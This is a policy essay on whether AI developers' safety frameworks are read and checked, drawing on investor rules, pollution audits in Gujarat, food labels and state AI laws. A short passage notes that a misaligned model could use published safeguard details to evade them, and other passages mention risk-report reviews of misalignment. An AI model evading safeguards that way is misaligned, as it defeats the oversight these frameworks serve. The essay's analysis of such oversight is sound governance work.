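Investors can sell their shares, refuse to fund the next training run or, in some circumstances, sue. For a long time, companies disclosed little for them to read. In October 2025, Strauss and O'Reilly complained in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that OpenAI and Anthropic could raise vast sums without the public filings required of listed companies, which themselves disclosed only "platitudes" about AI. Anthropic has since begun to make securities filings. Under American law, investors can sue over materially false statements in such filings, so a company takes on additional legal risk if it repeats its safety commitments there. As with SB 53, this risk gives its lawyers a reason to word the commitments cautiously.

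Strauss and O'Reilly want the SEC to require prompt notices of serious AI incidents on Form 8-K, the form investors seem to have noticed in the mining study. Reportable events would include significant changes to a company's safety guardrails, so a developer that weakened an important safeguard might have to tell its shareholders straight away. But they do not think the danger of a superintelligent system escaping human control belongs in company filings. They would limit disclosure to what affects a firm's operations, customers and earnings, so much of a safety framework would still be left out of the documents investors read.

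Strauss and O'Reilly give no example of an investor who has used a safety framework, and investors who do take an interest may push for weaker commitments. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that developers would discard their frameworks once these became inconvenient. As Gallagher summarises their reasoning, the investors and computing companies that pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate commitments that reduce their returns. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause fits the prediction, although it doesn't show that investors asked for the change. The same company can have many investors who want stronger safeguards because they fear an expensive lawsuit and many who want an earlier release because they fear losing the market to a rival.

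There is some indirect evidence that business customers make developers more open. In the 2025 transparency index, four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, more than double the average for companies that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a firm that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks and so asks more questions before buying. That explanation is reasonable, but it rests on four companies, one of which, Amazon, scored only 39. And a company that declined to take part argued that this type of transparency was inappropriate for firms focused on business customers. The index covers training data and computing more than catastrophic risk, so it cannot show that customers read safety frameworks.

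### Rivals and conditional safeguards

Rival developers have a reason to read each other's frameworks, because some companies now make their commitments depend on what competitors do. Suppose developer A promises not to release a model with dangerous hacking skills until it has strong protections in place, and developer B then releases an equally capable model without them. If A's framework allows it to relax its requirements in that situation, A can release its model with weaker protections and still comply with its framework. But A first has to decide whether B's model is comparable and whether B's safeguards are weaker, and it can judge this only from B's published documents and its own tests of B's product.

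The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave examples from the two top-ranked companies. One reviewer wrote that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. Anthropic had replaced its promise to pause on its own with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. In its summary, the institute attributes such conditions to only some of the four companies that weakened their promises to pause. But in the detailed discussion of frameworks, reviewers say that all the developers can apply their rules less strictly when competitors do not follow similar practices.

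The best defence of such a clause is that restraint may achieve little once a rival has released the same capability. If criminals can already use B's model to break into hospitals' computers, they lose very little when A withholds its own, and A loses customers to a less careful company. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that it didn't make sense to commit unilaterally while competitors were "blazing ahead". This argument is fairly strong for misuse but much weaker for loss of control, because a second model that might escape its developer adds a new danger whatever the first one does.

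A conditional clause also ties a careful developer to the least careful of its rivals. Suppose A has four competitors, and each has a 10 percent chance in a given year of releasing a comparable model without the safeguard. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.9^4 ≈ 34 percent

A's safeguard therefore has about a one in three chance of becoming optional within a year, even though each competitor will probably behave well. In practice the decisions are not independent. If the other developers have similar clauses, one careless release could free all of them from their commitments at once.

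A more hopeful argument is that the clause works as a deterrent. B gains less by dropping its safeguard first if it knows that A will immediately do the same. This works only if B can predict A's reaction and cares about it. A small developer trying to catch up might welcome looser rules for everyone. And if A's framework leaves it free to "consider" its response, B can predict very little.

The same disagreement arises over what rivals learn from each other's disclosures in general. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest that a developer may improve its practices to be seen as "best in class", especially when a competitor has publicly done better. But they also warn that if a developer revealed it was moving much more of its computing power to internal AI research, its rivals might feel pressure to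 speed up too. They present both as possibilities and have no measurements of either.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all ranked in the middle of the 2025 transparency index. OpenAI and Anthropic had the same result on 85 of its 100 criteria. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. They think large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

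When developers read each other's publications, standards may rise for improvements that take little effort but fall for commitments that could hurt the business. Writing a fuller system card because a competitor has one takes a few staff a few weeks. A company that kept a promise to pause could lose its position in the market, and the leading developers have recently weakened promises of that kind. The Future of Life Institute observes something similar in the 2026 calls for restraint. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they could support a slowdown, but none offered to go first. They would support one only if well-resourced competitors, including those in China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

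### Language models as readers

Language models can now do much of the reading. In 2025, Wan and colleagues had an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 search for information on the six companies that had not submitted reports, which the researchers also searched for by hand. On average, the agent missed information that the researchers had found on 8 of the 100 criteria for each company, but found additional information on 13. It did better than the researchers on five companies and equally well on the sixth, Alibaba.

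The agent was best at finding facts scattered across many web pages, such as a model's usage policies. It did worse on training data and computing, where the answer usually required a close reading of a few long documents. It also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, and the researchers needed considerable expertise to remove them. Models have improved a lot since then, so these results probably understate what an agent could do today.

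For safety frameworks, the main benefit of AI agents would be constant checking. Specialists have time to read every framework, but not to compare each one with every new system card, blog post and interview. An agent could do that on the day of a release, and could also look for changes that a developer had not announced. It might well have caught xAI's breach within minutes, because that only required comparing a score in one document with a limit in another, but it could not have told the Midas Project which model Google was running.

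If developers know that an agent will score their frameworks against a checklist, they can add a sentence for each item without changing anything else. The transparency index had a similar problem with human graders, which is partly why its criteria became stricter. A watchdog also has a conflict of interest when it relies on a model made by one of the companies it is checking. The Claude agent, for example, investigated six companies, including Anthropic, which makes Claude.

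The models that a framework is meant to control may also be able to read it. Charnock and colleagues point out that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could use details of a company's safeguards to evade them. They recommend publishing a general summary and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outside assessors. That would make evasion harder but leave researchers, journalists and watchdogs with less to check.

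The table sets out the evidence for each kind of reader and the pressure that reader can apply.

| Reader | Documented use | Power over the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Grade frameworks and wider disclosure | Bad publicity; have persuaded firms to disclose more, with no clear effect on safeguards |
| Watchdogs | Compared xAI's and Google's releases with their frameworks | Public criticism; can alert the press and officials |
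| Journalists | Reported xAI's breach and missing safety documents | Can prompt answers and late publication |
| Insurers | Evidence from nuclear power only; use of AI frameworks not established | Can raise premiums or refuse cover; little reason to price losses above the policy limit |
| Investors | No use of a framework established | Can withdraw money or sue; may prefer faster releases |
| Business customers | No use of a framework established, though firms that sell mainly to businesses disclose more | Can buy from a competitor |
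| Rivals | Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic make some commitments depend on competitors' conduct | Can shame a firm by doing better, or give it a reason to relax |
| Language models | Found company disclosures that researchers had missed | None of their own; make other readers faster |

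## Whether officials and auditors check the documents

Watchdog groups and language models can compare one published document with another, but without access to a company's systems they can't verify whether either is accurate. A law can give officials or auditors that access. Studies of stock markets and factory pollution suggest that disclosure rules achieve much less when nobody checks the disclosures.

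### The same rules with strict and lax enforcement

During the 2000s the European Union tightened its securities law with two directives, which every member state had to write into national law. The Market Abuse Directive covered insider trading and share price manipulation. The Transparency Directive, which covered company reports, mainly required each country to have an authority that regularly reviewed financial statements and acted on violations. It changed little about what companies had to publish.

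In *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation*, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2011) estimated the directives' effect by comparing member states that brought them into force at different times. They followed companies from 2001 to 2009 and measured liquidity, meaning how easily investors could trade a share. Their two measures were the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices and the proportion of days on which a share's return was zero. Liquidity improved by about 14 percent after the Market Abuse Directive and by 5 to 21 percent after the Transparency Directive.

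Liquidity improved most in countries that had regulated well in the past and enforced the new rules strictly. It did not change significantly in countries with weak past regulation and weak enforcement, although the same directives applied to them. Stricter enforcement helped only where the government already regulated well or the securities regulator already had plenty of staff. In a later version of the paper, Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2014) concluded that the common rules had widened the gap between countries with strong and weak regulation.

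The evidence that the directives improved liquidity is fairly convincing, because the estimated effect shrank when the researchers assumed earlier or later start dates for the rules. The evidence about enforcement is weaker, since a country that pays for a strong regulator probably has better courts too. Liquidity is a market outcome, so the study can't show that companies behaved better. But it suggests that California, New York and Illinois could get quite different results from nearly identical rules on frameworks.

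### Reported and measured pollution

The 1986 law requiring American factories to report their toxic pollution relies on the factories' own figures. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with concentrations measured by government monitors. Factories reported large falls in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar falls in concentrations.

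De Marchi and Hamilton also looked for suspicious numbers. In many collections of real measurements, low first digits are more common than high ones, a pattern called Benford's law. The expected share of numbers that start with the digit d is:

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30 percent of the numbers should therefore start with 1, and fewer than 5 percent with 9. People who guess or invent figures tend to fail to reproduce this pattern. The factories' figures for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not fit it.

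A factory that estimates its emissions and rounds the answer can also produce an odd pattern of digits, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone lied. Other researchers have since applied the same test to the reports as a whole and found no sign of widespread manipulation. The comparison with the monitors is more worrying because it suggests that some of the reported improvement didn't happen.

Closer oversight seems to improve reporting. Factories' lead figures became significantly more accurate after the US Environmental Protection Agency changed its rules on lead in 2001, according to *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014). That study also used Benford's law, so its findings share some of the method's uncertainty.

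No instrument can measure the security of an AI developer's model weights the way a monitor near a factory can measure lead in the air.

### Who chose and paid the auditors in Gujarat

The most useful evidence on how to organise checking comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to send the state's Pollution Control Board a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's smoke and waste water, and reports the readings. Originally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

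That system's safeguards looked serious. Audit teams needed qualified staff and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Yet factories and auditors said an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably weren't taking them all.

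Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year experiment at 473 factories. They chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the cost of a proper audit and left a small profit. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
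3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings closely. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The bonuses did not raise the average fee:

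(0.5 × 52,500) + (0.25 × 40,000) + (0.25 × 35,000) = 45,000 rupees

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also took repeat readings at factories under the old system, without having warned the auditors that they might. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of those factories were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit, with 73 percent falling between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings.

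Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, to between 5 and 6 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the experiment can't explain the change.

Average pollution from the factories also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network that several of the economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28 percent. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest factories. The 0.21 estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

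Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomize the bonuses separately. Honest auditing would probably have changed much less if nobody had acted on the reports. The Pollution Control Board could seriously hurt a factory that failed, and in the year before the study, about one factory in ten had its water or electricity cut off.

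Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015. J-PAL says that software now chooses the auditor without input from officials or auditors, and that factories pay a fixed cost.

### What officials can check for themselves

California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. SB 53 requires developers to send the office reports but does not give it the right to inspect a laboratory or rerun a test. The office has at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's report on the law before joining it.

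The state's Attorney General can find out more by opening an investigation, but the one into OpenAI began only after the Hugging Face hack, whereas routine checks would have to start before an incident.

New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers and already sends examiners into the companies it regulates. Its new AI office may be able to use its rule-making power to ask developers for more detail than the statute requires.

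The EU has the strongest formal powers. The European Commission's AI Office already receives unredacted frameworks, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand further documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. But if the securities study is a guide, these powers will achieve little without enough capable staff.

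The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues calls California's approach "trust but verify", and frameworks should be detailed enough for officials to verify. Suppose one developer promises to limit access to its model weights, and another promises that at most 40 employees will have access and that a log will record every use. An inspector could check the number and the log in an afternoon, but could spend weeks disputing what counts as limited access. If publishing the number would help a thief, the developer could give it only to officials.

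### The Illinois audit

California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Latham & Watkins distinguishes this requirement from a duty to have an audit. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the rules for the state's yearly audits, which begin in 2028.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer can impose security precautions, such as making auditors read material on its premises or restricting their notes.

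The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks. That section also requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the audit covers more than whether the developer kept its promises. The auditor must describe any material deviation, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the responsible managers have enough authority. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the required audit doesn't cover it.

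Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. Both can request access to the report, but the act still allows redactions. However, it also exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit reports that officials hold, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some.

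A developer can follow a federal regime instead if Illinois accepts it as equivalent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that, unlike California and New York, Illinois will accept only a regime that also requires independent audits.

The Illinois audit has some protections that Gujarat's original system lacked, but it leaves the choice of auditor with the company.

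| | Gujarat's original system | Gujarat experiment | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Factory | Researchers, at random | Developer |
| Who pays | Factory, at a market price | Central pool, at a fixed fee | Developer, at a price that can't depend on the result |
| Repeat checks | No routine checks | 20 percent of readings | None required |
| Pay for accuracy | None | Bonuses in the second year | None |
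| Limit on repeat business | Three years in a row | Random assignment | None in the audit rules |
| What the auditor checks | Pollution readings | Pollution readings | Compliance with the act and the developer's framework |
| Who sees the report | Factory and regulator | Factory and regulator | Developer; officials and the public see a redacted copy |

The ban on paying for a particular result doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An auditor who criticises a developer may be paid in full this year but lose the contract next year. Auditors in Gujarat were in much the same position under the old system, and rules on their qualifications and rotation did not keep them honest.

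Illinois auditors may still behave better. Part of each report will be public, so a scandal could damage an audit firm's reputation with its other clients. There will also be very few audits, and each will attract more attention than a routine visit to a textile factory. But Duflo and colleagues note that researchers have found similar conflicts of interest among credit rating agencies, which also publish their work and have reputations to protect.

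Illinois could copy the payment part of the Gujarat design fairly easily. Levi and colleagues explain that the state agency can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the act. With a change in the law, the same fees could pay for auditors the agency chooses.

Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations are qualified to assess frontier models and some already work with the developers. Repeat checks also lose some of their power when there are few clients. Suppose an auditor falsifies reports on ten factories, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of a repeat visit. The chance that at least one false report gets a second look is:

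1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89 percent

An auditor with a single AI developer as a client would face only a 20 percent chance of being rechecked. Illinois would therefore do better to recheck a sample of claims within every audit, for example by having a second team rerun a few model tests. Rerunning a test on a stored copy of a model may be more reliable than remeasuring smoke ten days later. But it would be much harder to recheck an auditor's judgement that managers have enough authority.

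### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers have given outside evaluators access before any statute requires it. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. In October 2026 it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six evaluators have company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices.

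METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research was very low. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines discussed in the review.

METR's later work drew on a private version of the next risk report and extensive unpublished data. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR also thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold for this danger. An outsider with only the published documents would have found it very hard to make that judgement.

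The terms of these reviews have changed. The METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. They report that they did not change their conclusions and that Anthropic made no redactions. For the November work, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

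Anthropic used that right heavily in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different view.

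Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The blogger SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

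METR questioned whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold, which is some evidence that it can disagree with the company in public. The criticism about authority is stronger, because Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, because the law requires the supervision.

In November, OpenAI announced a similar scheme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

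Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to a White House deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring outside auditors, according to Reuters. The agreement implements voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until the end of January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know what standards those auditors may need to apply.

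### Whether auditing a weak framework achieves anything

Critics can object that an audit is of little use if the document it checks against is weak. Suppose a framework says that senior staff will consider test results before every release. An auditor could confirm from the minutes that they met each time, and the developer would pass even if the tests were poor and the staff ignored the results. Since some compliance frameworks promise very little, a clean audit might give the public more confidence than the developer's precautions deserve.

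The results from Gujarat give this objection some support. Pollution fell, but the share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The Pollution Control Board reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, and those factories made most of the pollution cuts. Honest audits made the existing penalties more effective, but they could not make the rules stricter. Auditors of frontier frameworks have no legal limit on catastrophic risk to check against.

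The best reply is that an auditor can still uncover false or incomplete evidence. An Illinois auditor with access to a developer's records could find worrying test results that the developer had left out. The auditor could report the omission even if the framework was vague, because the act separately requires a summary of the results and forbids misleading statements. The auditor's list of deviations would also give the Attorney General a starting point for action before anyone got hurt.

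This reply is persuasive about honesty but not about safety. METR has gone further than the Illinois act requires by assessing whether Anthropic's models are dangerous, as well as whether Anthropic's account of them is sound. But nobody has to act on METR's findings. Illinois can fine a developer that breaks the act, but a developer could fully follow a weak framework, report truthfully that its model was dangerous and still pass the audit.

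## Food labels and firms that change even when few people read

If having to disclose is enough to change a firm, a framework could make a developer safer even when no auditor or official acts on it. Food labels are a good test of this because researchers have measured how both shoppers and manufacturers respond to them.

A label can lead a food company to improve its recipes in three ways, and only the first requires many people to read the label. Shoppers may switch to healthier products, so the company improves its recipe to win them back. The company may change the recipe in advance because it expects shoppers to switch, even if they wouldn't. Or having to measure and print an unflattering number may be enough, because managers learn something from it or find it embarrassing.

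In their research review *Disclosure*, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) use the term "telltale heart effect" for a firm's reaction to its own disclosure. The name comes from an Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart beating under the floor. Loewenstein and his co-authors suspect that companies overestimate how many people are looking, or feel guilty about what they have to reveal. If they are only overestimating, the effect may fade once they notice that customers have not reacted.

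### How much shoppers respond to calorie counts

The best evidence on shoppers comes from *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research. It combined the results of 16 randomised studies, which had almost 10,000 participants in total. For a 600-calorie meal, people who saw calorie labels chose 11 fewer calories, a fall of 1.8 percent. They may also have eaten 35 fewer, but Clarke and colleagues had little confidence in that figure because most of the studies behind it were short laboratory experiments. The review did not assess how food companies responded.

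A response this small in calories can still matter a great deal to a seller. Suppose 100 people would all have bought the same 600-calorie meal, and a label persuades ten of them to buy a rival's 500-calorie meal instead:

(90 × 600 + 10 × 500) / 100 = 590 calories

Average calories fall by only 1.7 percent, but the first seller loses 10 percent of its customers. A company that changes its recipe after a label appears may therefore be judging quite accurately how its customers will respond.

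### What manufacturers changed

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2018) pooled 60 studies of food labels, six of which measured what manufacturers did. Labelling reduced the artificial trans fat in products by 64 percent and the sodium by 9 percent. The trans-fat estimate comes from three studies, with a plausible range of 38 to 91 percent, and the range for sodium only just excludes zero. FoodNavigator-USA's *Study* (2019) reported no significant effect on total calories or saturated fat.

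Some American manufacturers changed their ingredients when the government required them to list trans fat on the nutrition panel. They could often substitute other fats cheaply, and they had a clear target because the rules let them print "0 g" if a serving contained less than half a gram. But doctors were warning about trans fat in the same years, and some cities were banning it from restaurants, so the label was probably not the only cause.

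A firm can also respond to a label without improving its products on average. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study comparing fast-food chains that had outlets in places requiring calorie counts on menus with chains that had no such outlets. The first group added more healthy main dishes, but its average calories per main dish did not fall relative to the other chains, presumably because its most fattening dishes became more fattening.

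Food labels are poor evidence on whether firms learn from measuring, because a cereal maker already knows how much sugar it buys. An American rule on workplace chemicals is more relevant, since it requires companies to evaluate the hazards and pass the information to employers and workers. The legal scholar Cynthia Estlund, quoted by Loewenstein and colleagues, concluded that the rule seems to affect employers' decisions more than workers'. She also thought it had more effect where a union could interpret the information, which suggests that employers care whether readers can understand what they disclose.

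### Chile's warning labels

Since June 2016, Chile has required a warning on the front of any processed, packaged food that exceeds a limit for sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits for solid food included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams. In *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023) studied 94 breakfast cereals using sales records from Walmart's Chilean stores and the nutrition tables on the packets.

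Sales of cereals with a warning fell by 26 percent relative to cereals without one. A warning apparently matters most when it corrects a mistaken belief. The fall was about 40 percent, and lasting, for cereals that people had wrongly thought were low in calories. When people already expected a cereal to be high in calories, sales dipped and then recovered within about six months.

Manufacturers changed their recipes too. Of the 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 were below it by 2018, eight of them almost exactly at the limit. Nine of the 27 cereals above the sugar limit moved below it. Across all the cereals, weighted by sales, sugar content fell by 11.5 percent and calories by 2.8 percent.

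Products collected just under the limits, a pattern economists call bunching, because the warning is all or nothing. If a cereal has 25 grams of sugar per 100 grams, cutting the sugar to 23 grams costs money but leaves the warning in place, while cutting it to 22 grams removes the warning. Cutting it to 15 grams costs more and changes nothing else on the front of the packet. A company that cares only about the warning will therefore stop just below the limit.

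The researchers had recipes only from 2016 and 2018, so they cannot tell whether companies in Chile changed their products before sales fell or afterwards. Companies had time to act in anticipation, since the government settled the details a year before the first warnings appeared. They also had another reason to avoid a warning, because the same law banned schools from selling labelled products and banned advertising them to children under 14.

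Soft drinks are a more puzzling case. Most people already knew which ones were sugary, and warnings shifted sales by only about 10 percent. Coca-Cola nevertheless changed the recipes of regular Fanta and Sprite in September 2017 so that they no longer carried sugar warnings. It may have overestimated how customers would react, wanted to keep advertising to children, or found sweetener cheap enough that even a small gain in sales was worth it.

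### Whether stopping just below the line is cheating

Companies may have gamed the label by changing products only enough to avoid a warning. A cereal with 22 grams of sugar is barely healthier than one with 23, yet only the second carries a warning. Interviews with Chilean shoppers suggested that they did not realise products might be just under the limits.

The wider evidence is more encouraging. *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) examines all the food Walmart sold in Chile and finds that customers bought 9 percent less sugar and 6 percent fewer calories per dollar spent after warning labels were introduced. Customers chose healthier products, and companies improved their recipes. The study compares purchases before and after the labels without a control group, but the drop was sharp and coincided with their introduction. Companies that cut one nutrient to avoid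 a warning usually improved several at once and rarely compensated by adding another.

How much firms changed their products depended on the food. Nearly all the yogurts above the sugar limit moved below it, but fewer than 10 percent of the cookies did. Yogurt makers can replace sugar with a sweetener, while cookies need sugar for bulk and may crumble without it. Chile tightened its limits in 2018 and 2019, as it had announced from the start, and by 2021 many products, mainly those that were cheap to reformulate, had moved again to just below the new limits.

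Barahona, Otero and Otero also used a model of the cereal market to estimate how much the new recipes benefited shoppers. They estimated that the labels' benefit was 70 percent larger than it would have been if companies had left their products and prices alone. The model counts only sugar and calories as unhealthy, so it treats whatever replaced them as harmless. It also suggests that a government should set the limit lower than it would if it only wanted to inform shoppers, because a stricter limit gives companies more reason to improve their products.

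On balance, bunching just below the threshold seems to have helped. Companies did only what was necessary to get there, but that meant taking sugar out of the food. The main doubt is that the figures come from manufacturers' own nutrition tables, so they can't distinguish a false table from a better recipe. However, anyone with a laboratory can buy the cereal and test it.

### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

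The most famous finding about Los Angeles County's restaurant grades has not held up well, though both critics and supporters of disclosure have treated the grades as a success.

In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began issuing hygiene grade cards for restaurants to put in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent and that an A grade brought in 5 percent more revenue than a B. The higher scores might have come from more generous inspectors, so they also looked at hospital admissions. They found that the cards had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent, and concluded that kitchens had become cleaner.

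The hospital finding was very influential. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that supporters cited the finding in 61 percent of the debates it identified. The researchers had wanted to use hospital admissions in a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, but admissions varied too much to detect even a 20 percent effect. They went back to the Los Angeles data to find out why an effect had been detectable there.

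Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. Records for a longer period showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California just beforehand. The main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, so illness was already falling across the region when restaurant grading began. In 1998, it fell more in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, than in Los Angeles.

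| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (grades from January 1998) | 25.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 24.8 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, which none of them had. The estimated effect was about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

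The original calculation also had a statistical flaw. Jin and Leslie used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, because clean kitchens should not affect them. The full calculation is a difference-in-differences with one more subtraction:

effect = (change in foodborne illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive illness in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

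But their version assumed that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Admissions for foodborne illness were falling while admissions for the others were rising, so their estimate of the grades' effect included some of a decline that was happening anyway. The effect disappeared when Ho and colleagues corrected this and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison.

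Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply. They wrote that illness had still fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, though not significantly relative to the rest of southern California, and suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the decline had begun in 1994, four years before the grades. They also argued that an effect spreading from Los Angeles should have appeared there first, but illness fell across the whole region at once. They report that Jin and Leslie now accept the corrected calculation as more trustworthy.

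Ho's side has the stronger argument, but that does not show the grades failed. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledged that the better methods could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions. They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, which may well be right. But without the hospital evidence, it is much harder to rule out lenient inspectors as an explanation for the scores.

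Newer evidence suggests that diners use hygiene scores when they see them at the right moment. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, posting scores on Yelp cut intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning cut intended purchases by a further 9 percent and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second warning.

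People could easily make the same mistake with AI. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, about half a year after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. If 2027 has fewer serious incidents than 2026, supporters may credit the law, but the hack also gave developers good reason to tighten their containment, just as egg producers improved their farms after the outbreak. Serious AI incidents are also much rarer than salmonella cases, so a one-year change may be mostly chance.

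### Which parts of a framework could work like a label

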